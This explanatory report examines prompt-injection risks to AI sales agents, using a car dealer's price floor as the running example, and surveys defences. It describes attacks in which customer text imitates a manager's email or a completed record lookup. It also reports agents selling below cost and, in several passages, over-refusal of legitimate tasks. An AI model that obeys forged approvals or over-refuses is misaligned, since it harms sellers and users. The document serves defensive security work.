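| AlignmentCheck | Asks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has a separate model read untrusted data | 25.0% |
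| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls and the values in them | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0% |

The 50.0% in the second row reflects one more successful attack out of 108, so it doesn't mean that Prompt Guard made things worse. Prompt Guard detected none of the data injections, though it caught about a third of the instruction injections. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through and sent the other 14 to a human for review, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14.

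These two defences and IsolateGPT check for a planted order or an action that doesn't fit the task, or they stop outside text from changing the plan. A data injection can succeed without a planted order, an off-task action or a change of plan, because the agent is still doing what the user asked. The more successful defences restrict which values the agent may use, or make trusted data harder to imitate.

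Random field names worked when the agent needed one particular field, because the attacker couldn't predict its tag, but not when the agent processed a whole list. For instance, an agent adding up all of a user's transactions included a forged one even though it had the wrong tag. A dealer's agent that requests "all approvals for this customer" might be vulnerable to the same attack.

CaMeL's normal version let attacks through because values lost their origin labels when the separate model extracted them from a tool result, which Choi and colleagues judged to be a bug. The strict version stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. Progent and the random names kept that figure above 80%. A negotiating agent has far fewer tools than an office assistant and one number that matters most, so a dealer might be able to use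 strict tracking and lose fewer ordinary tasks, but these tests can't show whether that is so.

### A manager's email inside the customer's

Suppose the dealer's agent also answers the sales mailbox. Its instructions allow it to go below the $18,500 floor only when an approval comes from the sales manager's address. The customer emails an offer of $17,000. Further down in the same email, she adds text formatted like a second email, sent from the manager's address and approving $17,000. The mail service has a single email, from the customer. If the model mistakes the added text for a separate email from the manager, the agent can issue the $17,000 quote while following its instructions exactly.

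This is an inference from the research. Choi and colleagues tested email, web and coding agents but not price negotiation, so their percentages don't show how often the trick would work on a dealer's agent. The closest evidence is their demonstrations with ChatGPT and Claude connected to an email account. When the user asked who had sent a message, each assistant named the forged sender. Less is at stake in answering a question than in selling a car, and a dealer's agent might look for other evidence before issuing a quote.

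The forgery is more convincing than an email a customer pastes into the chat, because the manager's address appears to be in a field that only the mail service can fill in. The dealer's rule about addresses is sensible, but it doesn't stop the attack, and an attacker can learn from it whose address to use.

In a demonstration on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a developer told a coding agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer had suggested. A stranger had posted a comment that included text made to look like a separate comment from a maintainer, and the agent mistook the stranger's command for the maintainer's. The attack worked on Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google).

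### A check that never took place

Even if the dealer tells the agent to look up the approval record before every sale below the floor, an attacker can also imitate the lookup result, because the model reads that result in the conversation history.

Choi and colleagues did this with the same three coding agents. A developer asked the agent to review a proposed change to a program and accept it if it looked good. The agent first read a description written by the person proposing the change. The description imitated the next step of the review, including a request for the new code and a harmless-looking result. The agent concluded that it had already inspected the code and moved to accept the change without fetching the real code, which was malicious.

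In the car sale, the customer would fake both a lookup of her approval and the resulting record for $17,000. The agent might then skip the real lookup because the history already seems to contain one. Amit's free-flight demonstration, described earlier, also relied on fabricated tool results. Neither experiment involved a real approval record, but both suggest that telling a model to check the record doesn't guarantee that it will.

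Asking a person to confirm may not help much either. The coding agents asked the developer before acting, but they had already accepted the forgery. Claude Code's request described the stranger's command as the maintainer's suggestion. A sales manager would know whether she had approved $17,000, but a colleague covering for her on a Saturday might click yes if asked to confirm "the price the manager approved".

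An attacker needs to know roughly how the agent lays out its data. She can learn this by reading the code of an open-source agent or by running a copy herself. For services such as ChatGPT, the researchers had to extract the format by prompting the model. Choi told The Hacker News (2026) that a company's smaller models tend to share the format of its larger ones and are easier to break. A customer can't inspect a dealer's server, but she may be able to get her own copy of the product the dealer uses.

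OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack was valid, according to The Hacker News. As of July 2026, Choi had not heard of any shipped or planned fix, and no one had publicly reported use of the attack outside research.

### What a genuine sender proves

A seller can avoid being fooled by a forged sender line by taking the sender's identity from the mail system instead of from what the model reads. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built on this idea. A program outside the model labels each text with its origin and ignores any identity claimed inside the text. Before the agent takes a sensitive action, a second program checks that the important values appear in text from an accepted source. If $17,000 appeared only in the customer's email, the quote would fail this check.

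With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time across four models on the AgentDyn benchmark. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of its ordinary tasks, down from 46.7% without the defence. However, ROPE treats the user's request as trusted, and in a dealer's chat the user is the customer, so the dealer would have to treat her messages as untrusted. ROPE also checks for a matching value, so a genuine record approving $17,000 for another buyer might pass.

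Knowing who sent a message doesn't tell you what that person may approve. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that signatures and account credentials don't convey an agent's level of authorisation. Similarly, a genuine email from one of the dealer's salespeople doesn't show that he can approve $17,000.

A message with a genuine signature can still be false. In an example from *PCM* (2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. If a prompt injection caused the first agent to make that request, the signature is genuine but the request is still wrong. A dealer whose sales agent passes approvals to a separate ordering agent would face the same problem.

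Proving a sender's identity can do harm. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested agents that ran on the model Minimax-M3 inside several programs. Hiding the displayed identities improved 20 of 24 measurements. Proving that those identities were genuine increased the final harm in every program, which the study attributes to the agents finding the names more credible. The result comes from one model, but it gives dealers a reason to be wary of putting a "verified" label beside a salesperson's name, because the agent may treat the label as permission to accept his price.

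## Can models be trained, or filters built, to reject these messages?

Training and filters now stop most override messages aimed at the best models, though an attacker who keeps trying sometimes gets through. They are much less effective against forged approvals, which contain no order for a model to refuse.

### Teaching a model whom to obey

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which instruction to follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formalised a priority order in 2024, according to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models keep to such an order. On this view, a customer who gets the agent to drop its floor price exploits the same failure as one who gets it to reveal its system prompt, because in both cases the model follows a lower-ranked source over a higher one.

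*When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how two developers now rank instructions. OpenAI puts its own root rules first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and gives tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic uses a similar order for Claude but says it isn't strict.

A model needs examples of conflicting instructions to learn which ones rank higher. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) starts with system prompts and user requests that are compatible. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rewrites half of the requests so that part of each one conflicts with its system prompt. Training rewards the model for rejecting the conflicting part while still helping with the rest. In the car sale, a customer might ask about the tyres and demand that the agent forget its floor price. The agent should answer the question and keep the floor.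 The compatible half matters too, because a model trained only on conflicts could get the full reward by distrusting every customer.

The choice of conflicts in the training data affects what the model learns. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals and constraints, and reports that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases where two goals conflict. A car dealer's chatbot faces roughly this kind of conflict when a visitor asks it for a Python script. Adding goal-goal conflicts to the training data made two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, follow the ranking of instructions better on a wide range of tasks they had not seen in training.

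A ranking with four levels is also coarse for a business, which may want to rank the owner above the sales manager and the manager above the salespeople. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes numbering each instruction and telling the model to follow the one with the higher number when instructions conflict. In one example, a developer's setting with a value of 82 overrides two instructions with values of 61 and 40, one of which is the user's. Different parts of a message can have different numbers. But something has to assign the numbers, and a program that gave a pasted note the manager's number because the note had the manager's name on it would help the forger.

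### Why a ranking can't settle the facts

An agent could follow the ranking perfectly and still accept a forged approval. The customer's statement that the manager approved $17,000 doesn't conflict with the system prompt, so the ranking has no conflict to resolve. Her low rank doesn't help the agent judge whether the statement is true, because the agent has to believe some of what customers tell it, such as which car they want.

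A dealer can make the ranking more useful by writing in the system prompt that only an approval record counts as approval, whatever a customer says. A customer who insists that the agent take her word is then asking it to break a higher-ranked rule, which is the kind of conflict that training covers. This helps only if the agent can tell a genuine record from a forged one, and Choi and colleagues got models to accept forged records.

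Tests of instruction ranking may also reveal little about how an agent uses its tools. *IH-Benchmark* points out that IHEval, an earlier test, supplied ready-made tool calls and results. The model never had to choose a tool in a working system, as the dealer's agent must when it issues a quote.

### Filters on either side of the model

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model. An input filter checks a message or document before the agent acts on it, and an output filter checks the agent's reply or tool call before it takes effect.

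An input filter has a fair chance of catching an override that resembles known attacks. The crudest kind blocks a list of phrases, but David C warns against this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) because an attacker can reword the message in endless ways. An output filter checks the agent's reply, so it can flag a one-dollar quote for a $20,000 car however the customer worded the message.

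The polite forged approval is harder for both input and output filters to catch. An input filter that blocked every message about a manager's approval would also block customers who really had approval. An output filter would receive a quote for $17,000, which is within the manager's limit, and a note that the manager had approved it. Without access to the dealer's records, it would have no more information than the agent did. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a filter that looked for planted instructions detected none of the forged records.

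Filters can still help a lot with planted instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, describes tests of probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In coding tasks, the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%. Auto mode, a stronger set-up, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a browser, it cut successful attacks on Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7% of attempts to zero.

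These probes would be useful for a service history that contains a hidden line, if the dealer's agent reads it through a tool, but they don't inspect what a customer types. Anthropic's card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, so its figures don't measure direct injection.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a list of old attacks may fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks to beat each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences.

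In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed messages, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the scores to write better ones. Some versions used reinforcement learning, some used a search that built new messages from the best earlier ones, and some used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

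The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences change how the prompt is arranged. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

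One message that defeated prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a validation step that an access policy required before the user's request. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the attacker's task appeared to be part of fulfilling it. The message resembles the invented compliance rule that emptied the Wall Street Journal's vending machine more than an order to ignore the system prompt.

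Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing that would take. They also warn that their attack success rates aren't comparable across defences. A typical car buyer won't rent a cluster of processors to save $1,500, but she might copy a message from somebody who did. The human competitors also beat the defences without a cluster.

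Developers have since built their own attackers to train models against. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a model that attacks other models and improves through self-play (*GPT-Red*, 2026). The company wants to use it to find and fix weaknesses before wider deployment.

Finding more attacks doesn't necessarily make a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who used two tools to attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions against three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. Training on the larger collection gave the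 weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. RL-Hammer could pass its own check for variety by changing capital letters.

Their remedy, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves what the user asked for. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their messages over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were known weak spots.

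In a dealer's chat, PIPETTE's check would work in the customer's favor, because she is the user and she asked for the $17,000 quote. A dealer would have to train the agent to check its actions against the seller's rules instead.

In an example from August 2026, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Rehberger arranged a website and its files so that the agent's own sensible-looking steps ended with it running his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. A forged approval likewise does not change the agent's task.

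### One attempt or two hundred

Developers' figures depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. These come from different tests, so they show the effect of repetition better than they rank the models:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
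| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and describes a 2025 model. VentureBeat took the second row from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which also gives a rate of 57.1% within 200 attempts with safeguards on. The last three rows come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card. Gray Swan is a security company that runs attack competitions and tests models for developers.

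If the attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap at a hundred attempts suggests that the scenarios differ a lot, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and failing in others no matter how often the attacker tries.

Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 shows this more directly. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded when the model could reason before acting. All the successes were in 13 of the scenarios. A dealer's agent is a single scenario, and the dealer can't tell from the average whether the agent resembles those 13 or the 27 that withstood every attempt.

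Sellers can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they want to break, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the message right. For example, a dealer who notices one customer asking for the same $17,000 quote in eight new chats has a good reason to phone her.

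Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference in testing should not favour Claude. But Anthropic chose which results to publish. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. The direct figure applies to a customer typing into a chat. Neither figure can be compared with a rate within 15 attempts unless both count attempts in the same way.

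Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, which it says it funds independently. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models came close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A seller who buys a negotiating agent from a software company should therefore ask which model it runs on, because the model could matter more than anything in the system prompt.

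### Whether anyone can eliminate the problem

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, unlike SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, but a language model has no equivalent separation. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

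The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. GPT-Red, OpenAI's 2026 project to find and repair weaknesses before each release, is consistent with that view, because OpenAI can do this work without expecting to find every weakness.

The Decoder's headline is more hopeful, and the result behind it is impressive. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, each attempted ten times. But even if all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would not be surprising with a true success rate of around 0.2%. The scenarios also came from one product and one set of attackers, and Rehberger's attack on Claude Code shows how much a new idea can raise a success rate that had been zero.

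Developers have greatly reduced the success rate of these attacks, but nobody can guarantee that it is zero. Whether the remaining risk matters to a car dealer depends on how much one successful attack costs. Limits enforced in ordinary code can cap that cost.

### A buyer that learned to keep to its budget

Training can also make an agent better at bargaining, and one result looks at first like a defence against manipulation. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the researchers trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from another model. After each deal the buyer received a reward of

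*R* = (*B* − *P*)/|*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the agreed price and *C* the seller's cost. Walking away earned nothing, and offering more than the budget ended the negotiation with a penalty of −1.

The researchers then had the seller plead desperately for a higher price at every turn. Before training, the buyer exceeded its budget in 7.81% of these negotiations. After training, it did so in 0.20%, or one of 512.

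This is good evidence that training can stop an agent from giving in to sad stories, but it isn't evidence about prompt injection. The researchers had the seller beg, but didn't have it tell the buyer to ignore its instructions, imitate a system message or claim that somebody had raised the budget. The budget was also absolute, so the buyer never had to decide whether an exception applied. The penalty was easy to calculate because the training program could compare the offer with the known budget.

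In the same way, a dealer could train a selling agent never to sell below $18,500. To teach it about approvals, the dealer would need examples of genuine and false ones, labeled for the training program. If customers with genuine approvals and customers with false ones wrote the same messages, the agent could learn only how often such claims had been true in the examples.

The trained buyer's firmness also lost it some deals. It reached a deal with the begging seller in 77% of negotiations, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, which never exceeded its budget even without this training. The trained buyer got much better prices when it did agree, so losing some deals was probably worth it there. It might not be worth it for a dealer trying to sell a car that has sat unsold for three months.

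### The cost of suspicion

An agent that refuses a genuine approval can lose a sale that the manager wanted. Help Net Security notes that standard training against injections can teach agents to give up whenever data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. Filters can also block the user's task. PromptGuard, for example, discards every document it flags, including whatever the agent needed from it. A dealer's agent would lose a customer's entire service history because of one bad line. Under one attack, an agent behind PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

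Better security doesn't always reduce task completion this much. When nobody was attacking, the model completed 64.95% of its tasks after training with PIPETTE, up slightly from 61.86% before.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Claude Code measure both kinds of error on the same models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, the highest rate of four models, but succeeded on only 91.55% of legitimate and dual-use requests. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 89.00%, but succeeded on 99.82% of the legitimate and dual-use ones. Anthropic acknowledges in Sonnet 5's system card that the model over-refuses on such tasks more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

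Results on programming requests don't predict well how often an agent would turn away a customer with a real approval. The dealer could measure that directly by replaying old conversations in which the manager had approved a price and counting the agent's refusals.

How suspicious the agent should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the agent can't check the records. If it refuses a genuine approval, the dealer loses the profit *m* on that sale, and if it believes a false one, the dealer loses *d*. Accepting every claim is then better than refusing every claim only if the share of claims that are true is greater than *d*/(*d* + *m*). If *m* is $500 and *d* is $1,500, because the customer would otherwise have paid the floor price, more than three in four claims would have to be true.

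That share can change quickly. Strangers went to the Watsonville chatbot only after seeing someone else's screenshots, and if a dealer became known for believing its customers, more customers would soon lie to it.

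## Can the price limit be enforced outside the model?

A seller can enforce its floor price outside the model by using ordinary code to block any price the model proposes below the floor before the system quotes or charges it. The code compares the proposed price with the floor and never reads the conversation, so neither an override message nor a forged approval can change the result.

### Agents that break their limits without an attacker

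Sellers have a reason to enforce the price limit outside the model even if no customer attacks. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The researchers gave each seller the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost, and each buyer one of five budgets. They prompted sellers never to accept less than the wholesale cost and buyers never to exceed their budget.

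Sellers nevertheless sold below cost in some cases, from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. Buyers went over budget in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases. Most sellers sold below cost more often when the buyer's budget was 20% below the wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose to almost 18.5%, and even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at any other budget, occasionally did so.

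GPT-4o read the chats to find the price and decide whether there was a deal, so some of these violations may be its misreadings. All nine models are also old. But even at the best seller model's rate, about three cars in every thousand would be sold at a loss, and a single price comparison in code would prevent those sales.

### A quote tool that rejects low prices

In the simplest design, the agent haggles as before and the dealer changes only the quote tool. The agent calls the tool with the car's stock number and a price *p*. The tool looks up that car's floor price *F* in the dealer's database. If *p* ≥ *F*, it stores a quote. If not, it returns an error, and the agent has to offer the customer a different price. At checkout, the payment system charges the amount in the stored quote and takes no price from the chat.

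If a customer convinces the agent that cars now cost a dollar, the agent calls the tool with $1. The tool rejects the price because it is below the $18,500 floor, and the customer gets no quote. A note approving $17,000 fails in the same way whether it is forged or genuine, so exceptions below the floor need a separate route that the code can also check.

The comparison is simple, but the dealer can easily get the details around it wrong. The tool has to look up the floor itself, because if the agent supplied both the price and the floor, the customer might have influenced both. *VeriGuard* (2025) has a similar weakness. It verifies its policy code before using it, but in its experiments a language model fills in the values that the code checks.

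The dealer also has to fix the currency, since a check that compares only numbers would accept 18,500 Mexican pesos. The check has to cover every tool that can change what the customer pays. Tenable's demonstration agent set the price of a trip to $0 through a general tool for editing reservations, so a price floor in a separate quote tool would not have prevented it.

### A program that picks each offer

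A stricter design takes the choice of price away from the model. Xia, He and colleagues introduced it as OG-Narrator (offer generator and narrator) in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024). They built it for buyers because the 14 models in their main test made first offers averaging 81% to 100% of their budgets, which left little room to haggle.

In turn *t* of at most *t*ₘ turns, the program calculates

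*p* = (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/*t*ₘ) × *B*

where *B* is the buyer's budget. With a budget of $19,500, the offers start at about half of that and rise in equal steps towards the full amount. If the seller's latest price is no higher than *p*, the program accepts it. Otherwise the program offers *p*. The model then receives this decision and writes a message to go with it.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 930 Amazon products, with GPT-3.5 as the seller. They report that it raised the buyer's deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. All seven buyer models they tried it on went from an overall loss to a profit. Phi-2, a small model without chat training, completed 47 valid negotiations on its own and 890 with the method.

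These results should worry anyone who lets a model choose the seller's prices. In about 40 negotiations per buyer model, the buyer's budget was no higher than the seller's cost, so the seller could not make a profit at any price the buyer would pay. GPT-3.5 still sold in 66% to 88% of them, against buyers that simply raised their offers by a fixed step each turn.

Xia and colleagues didn't test a seller's version but say that one could start high and come down. For the car, a matching formula would be

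*p* = *L* − (*L* − *F*) × *t*/*t*ₘ

where *L* is the $20,000 list price and *F* the $18,500 floor. Over ten turns, the price would fall by $150 a turn and stop at the floor, whatever the customer wrote.

A customer who notices the pattern can send ten messages. *FishBargain* (2025), a bargaining agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, is less predictable. A planner first chooses an action, such as making a counter-offer. A program then draws a price at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price, and the model writes a message with that price.

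A model will usually still have to extract the customer's offer from her message. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because if the model misreads $18,000 as $19,000, the program issues a quote for $19,000 and she can refuse it. The greater drawback is lost flexibility. The program can't lower the price for worn tyres while ignoring a sad story unless the dealer finds a way to include the tyres in the formula.

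### Company policy turned into checks

Besides a price floor, a dealer may have dozens of rules covering deposits, trade-ins, delivery and who gets which discount. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system, now known as ToolGuard, that turns a written policy into code.

Before the agent goes live, a language model reads the policy document and matches each rule to the tools it affects. For each rule, it writes examples of requests that obey the rule and requests that break it. Another step turns those examples into tests and generates code until the code passes or the attempts run out. A person can review the list of rules during this process. Once the agent is running, the code checks each tool call before it is executed. If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan.

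Zwerdling and colleagues tested this on 22 simulated airline conversations in which the customer asked for something the policy forbade. Without the checks, the agent handled 5 of the 22 correctly in all ten attempts. Showing it the policy again before every action raised the number to 6, while using the generated code raised it to 11.

However, the generated code wasn't very reliable. The best version passed 82% of handwritten tests on average, or 75% when a model had also matched the rules to tools. A dealer should probably write the floor check by hand, since it takes a few lines, and use generated code for the many less common rules.

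ToolGuard is now part of Langflow, a tool for building agents. In an example from Langflow's blog (2026), a clinic gives a 10% discount to Gold members only. The developer types this rule as a sentence, reviews the code ToolGuard generates and switches it on. The rule's reliability depends on how the clinic identifies customers. If the agent takes the membership number from the chat, a Regular customer could pass the check by typing in a Gold member's number.

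Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, retested ToolGuard with newer models on 50 airline tasks. In 24 of them the agent should refuse, and in 26 it should carry out a proper request after the right preliminary steps. They compared ToolGuard with their own system, in which a second language model reads the whole conversation and a checklist before allowing the call. The table counts tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts:

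| Model | Checks | Improper requests (of 24) | Proper requests (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 |

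ToolGuard made every model better at refusing, but it more than halved Sonnet's successes on proper requests. Kang and colleagues attribute this drop to the code's inability to read the conversation. By their count, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results, such as whether the customer had confirmed a booking. Zwerdling and colleagues, however, list the chat history among the code's inputs, so the two papers disagree about whether the code has access to the conversation.

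They also put the problem into a formula. Let *A* be the tool call, *H* the history before it, and *P* the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A check that sees only *A* has a minimum expected squared error of

E[*P*(1 − *P*)] + E[Var(*P* | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from not seeing the history. It is positive whenever the same call would be right after one conversation and wrong after another.

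With a fixed price floor, both terms are zero. A quote for $18,400 breaks the rule and one for $18,600 obeys it, whatever was said beforehand, so a check can ignore the conversation without losing accuracy. This no longer holds once the manager can approve $17,000, because the tool call looks the same whether or not she approved it.

Letting the check read the conversation has a drawback too. When Kang and colleagues had the customer falsely claim a supervisor's approval, PolicyGuard's score on improper requests with GPT-5.4 fell from 24 tasks to 21, while the unprotected agent's score stayed at 18. The drop is small and could be partly chance, but the false claim wouldn't have affected a few lines of code that compare $17,000 with $18,500.

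Other systems extend the idea beyond single calls. *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns a policy into a graph of required steps and tracks the customer's requests through it over several turns. It raised scores on the same all-four-attempts measure by an average of 20 percentage points. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), also from IBM, can pause before a sensitive tool runs and wait for someone to approve it.

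### Tracking where a price came from

All three designs protect the price in a particular tool. CaMeL, the defence that did best against forged records in Choi and colleagues' tests, uses a more general method called information-flow control. It records where every value came from and checks that origin before the value reaches a sensitive tool.

CaMeL uses two language models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. The first sees only the trusted request and writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The second reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts what the program needs, but can't change the program's steps. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a special interpreter then runs the program, tracks each value's origin and checks the policy before every tool call. If an email tries to replace the recipient's address,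 the second model may extract the false address, but the policy blocks the call that would use it.

The bookkeeping is simple in principle. If the program calculates *z* from *x* and *y*, then

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

so a price that the program works out from the list price and the customer's message counts as coming from both. The quote tool could then require every source of the price to be the dealer's own database.

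Such a rule would make haggling impossible, because an agreed price usually starts as the customer's offer. The dealer therefore needs a rule that lets a customer's price reach the quote tool if it is at least the floor. The customer's offer of $18,700 passes, but the $17,000 in her pasted note is blocked, however official the note looks, because it came from her and is below the floor.

A customer's text can also influence a value indirectly. Suppose the dealer's database stores a "manager's special" of $17,000, and the program charges that price whenever the second model reports that the manager has approved it. The number comes from a trusted source, but whether the program uses it depends on the customer's text. Strict tracking counts that influence too.

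*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, while completing about as many tasks as an agent without it. Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped all of Choi and colleagues' forged records, and with it the agent failed more than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

Like ROPE, CaMeL trusts the user's request, which in a dealer's chat comes from the customer. The customer could ask for a program that sells her the car for a dollar, and only the policy on the quote tool would stop it. The dealer would do better to write the program itself, to read an offer, compare it with the current price, and then accept or counter. That design would be very close to Xia and colleagues' offer generator.

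### What ten bad sales cost

The value of a floor is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the dealer's agent has 10,000 conversations, 1% of the customers are hostile, and 10% of those succeed. The expected loss against the list price is

*N* × *h* × *s* × (*L* − *p*)

where *N* is the number of conversations, *h* the hostile share, *s* the attackers' success rate, *L* the list price and *p* what the attackers pay. That gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 bad sales. At $1 each for a $20,000 car, they cost the dealer $199,990. With the floor at $18,500, they cost $15,000.

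Without a floor, the dealer would have to cut the attackers' success rate from 10% to 0.75% to get the same reduction. Some current models may be that resistant, but the dealer would have to trust them to resist attacks nobody has invented yet. The floor limits the loss on each car to the same amount however often attacks succeed.

Both losses are a little overstated, because honest customers don't pay the list price either. If they usually settle at $19,200, the ten bad sales cost $191,990 without the floor and $7,000 with it.

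But the floor can also become the normal price. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations would have ended in an honest sale at $19,200, but word gets around that the agent will always go down to $18,500 if pushed. The dealer loses $700 on each sale, or $700,000 in total, which is over three times the loss from selling ten cars for $1 each. This loss is also much harder to notice, because the dealer has allowed every sale at $18,500, while a $1 sale stands out in the accounts. The $1 sale may not even go through, as the Watsonville dealer never handed over the Tahoe.

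### Pushed to the floor

The experiments suggest that agents lose a lot of money this way. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a strong buyer (DeepSeek-R1) paid a GPT-3.5 seller 14.13% less than it paid a seller as strong as itself. The average shortfall across three weak sellers was 9.5%. A price floor at wholesale cost would have prevented little of this loss.

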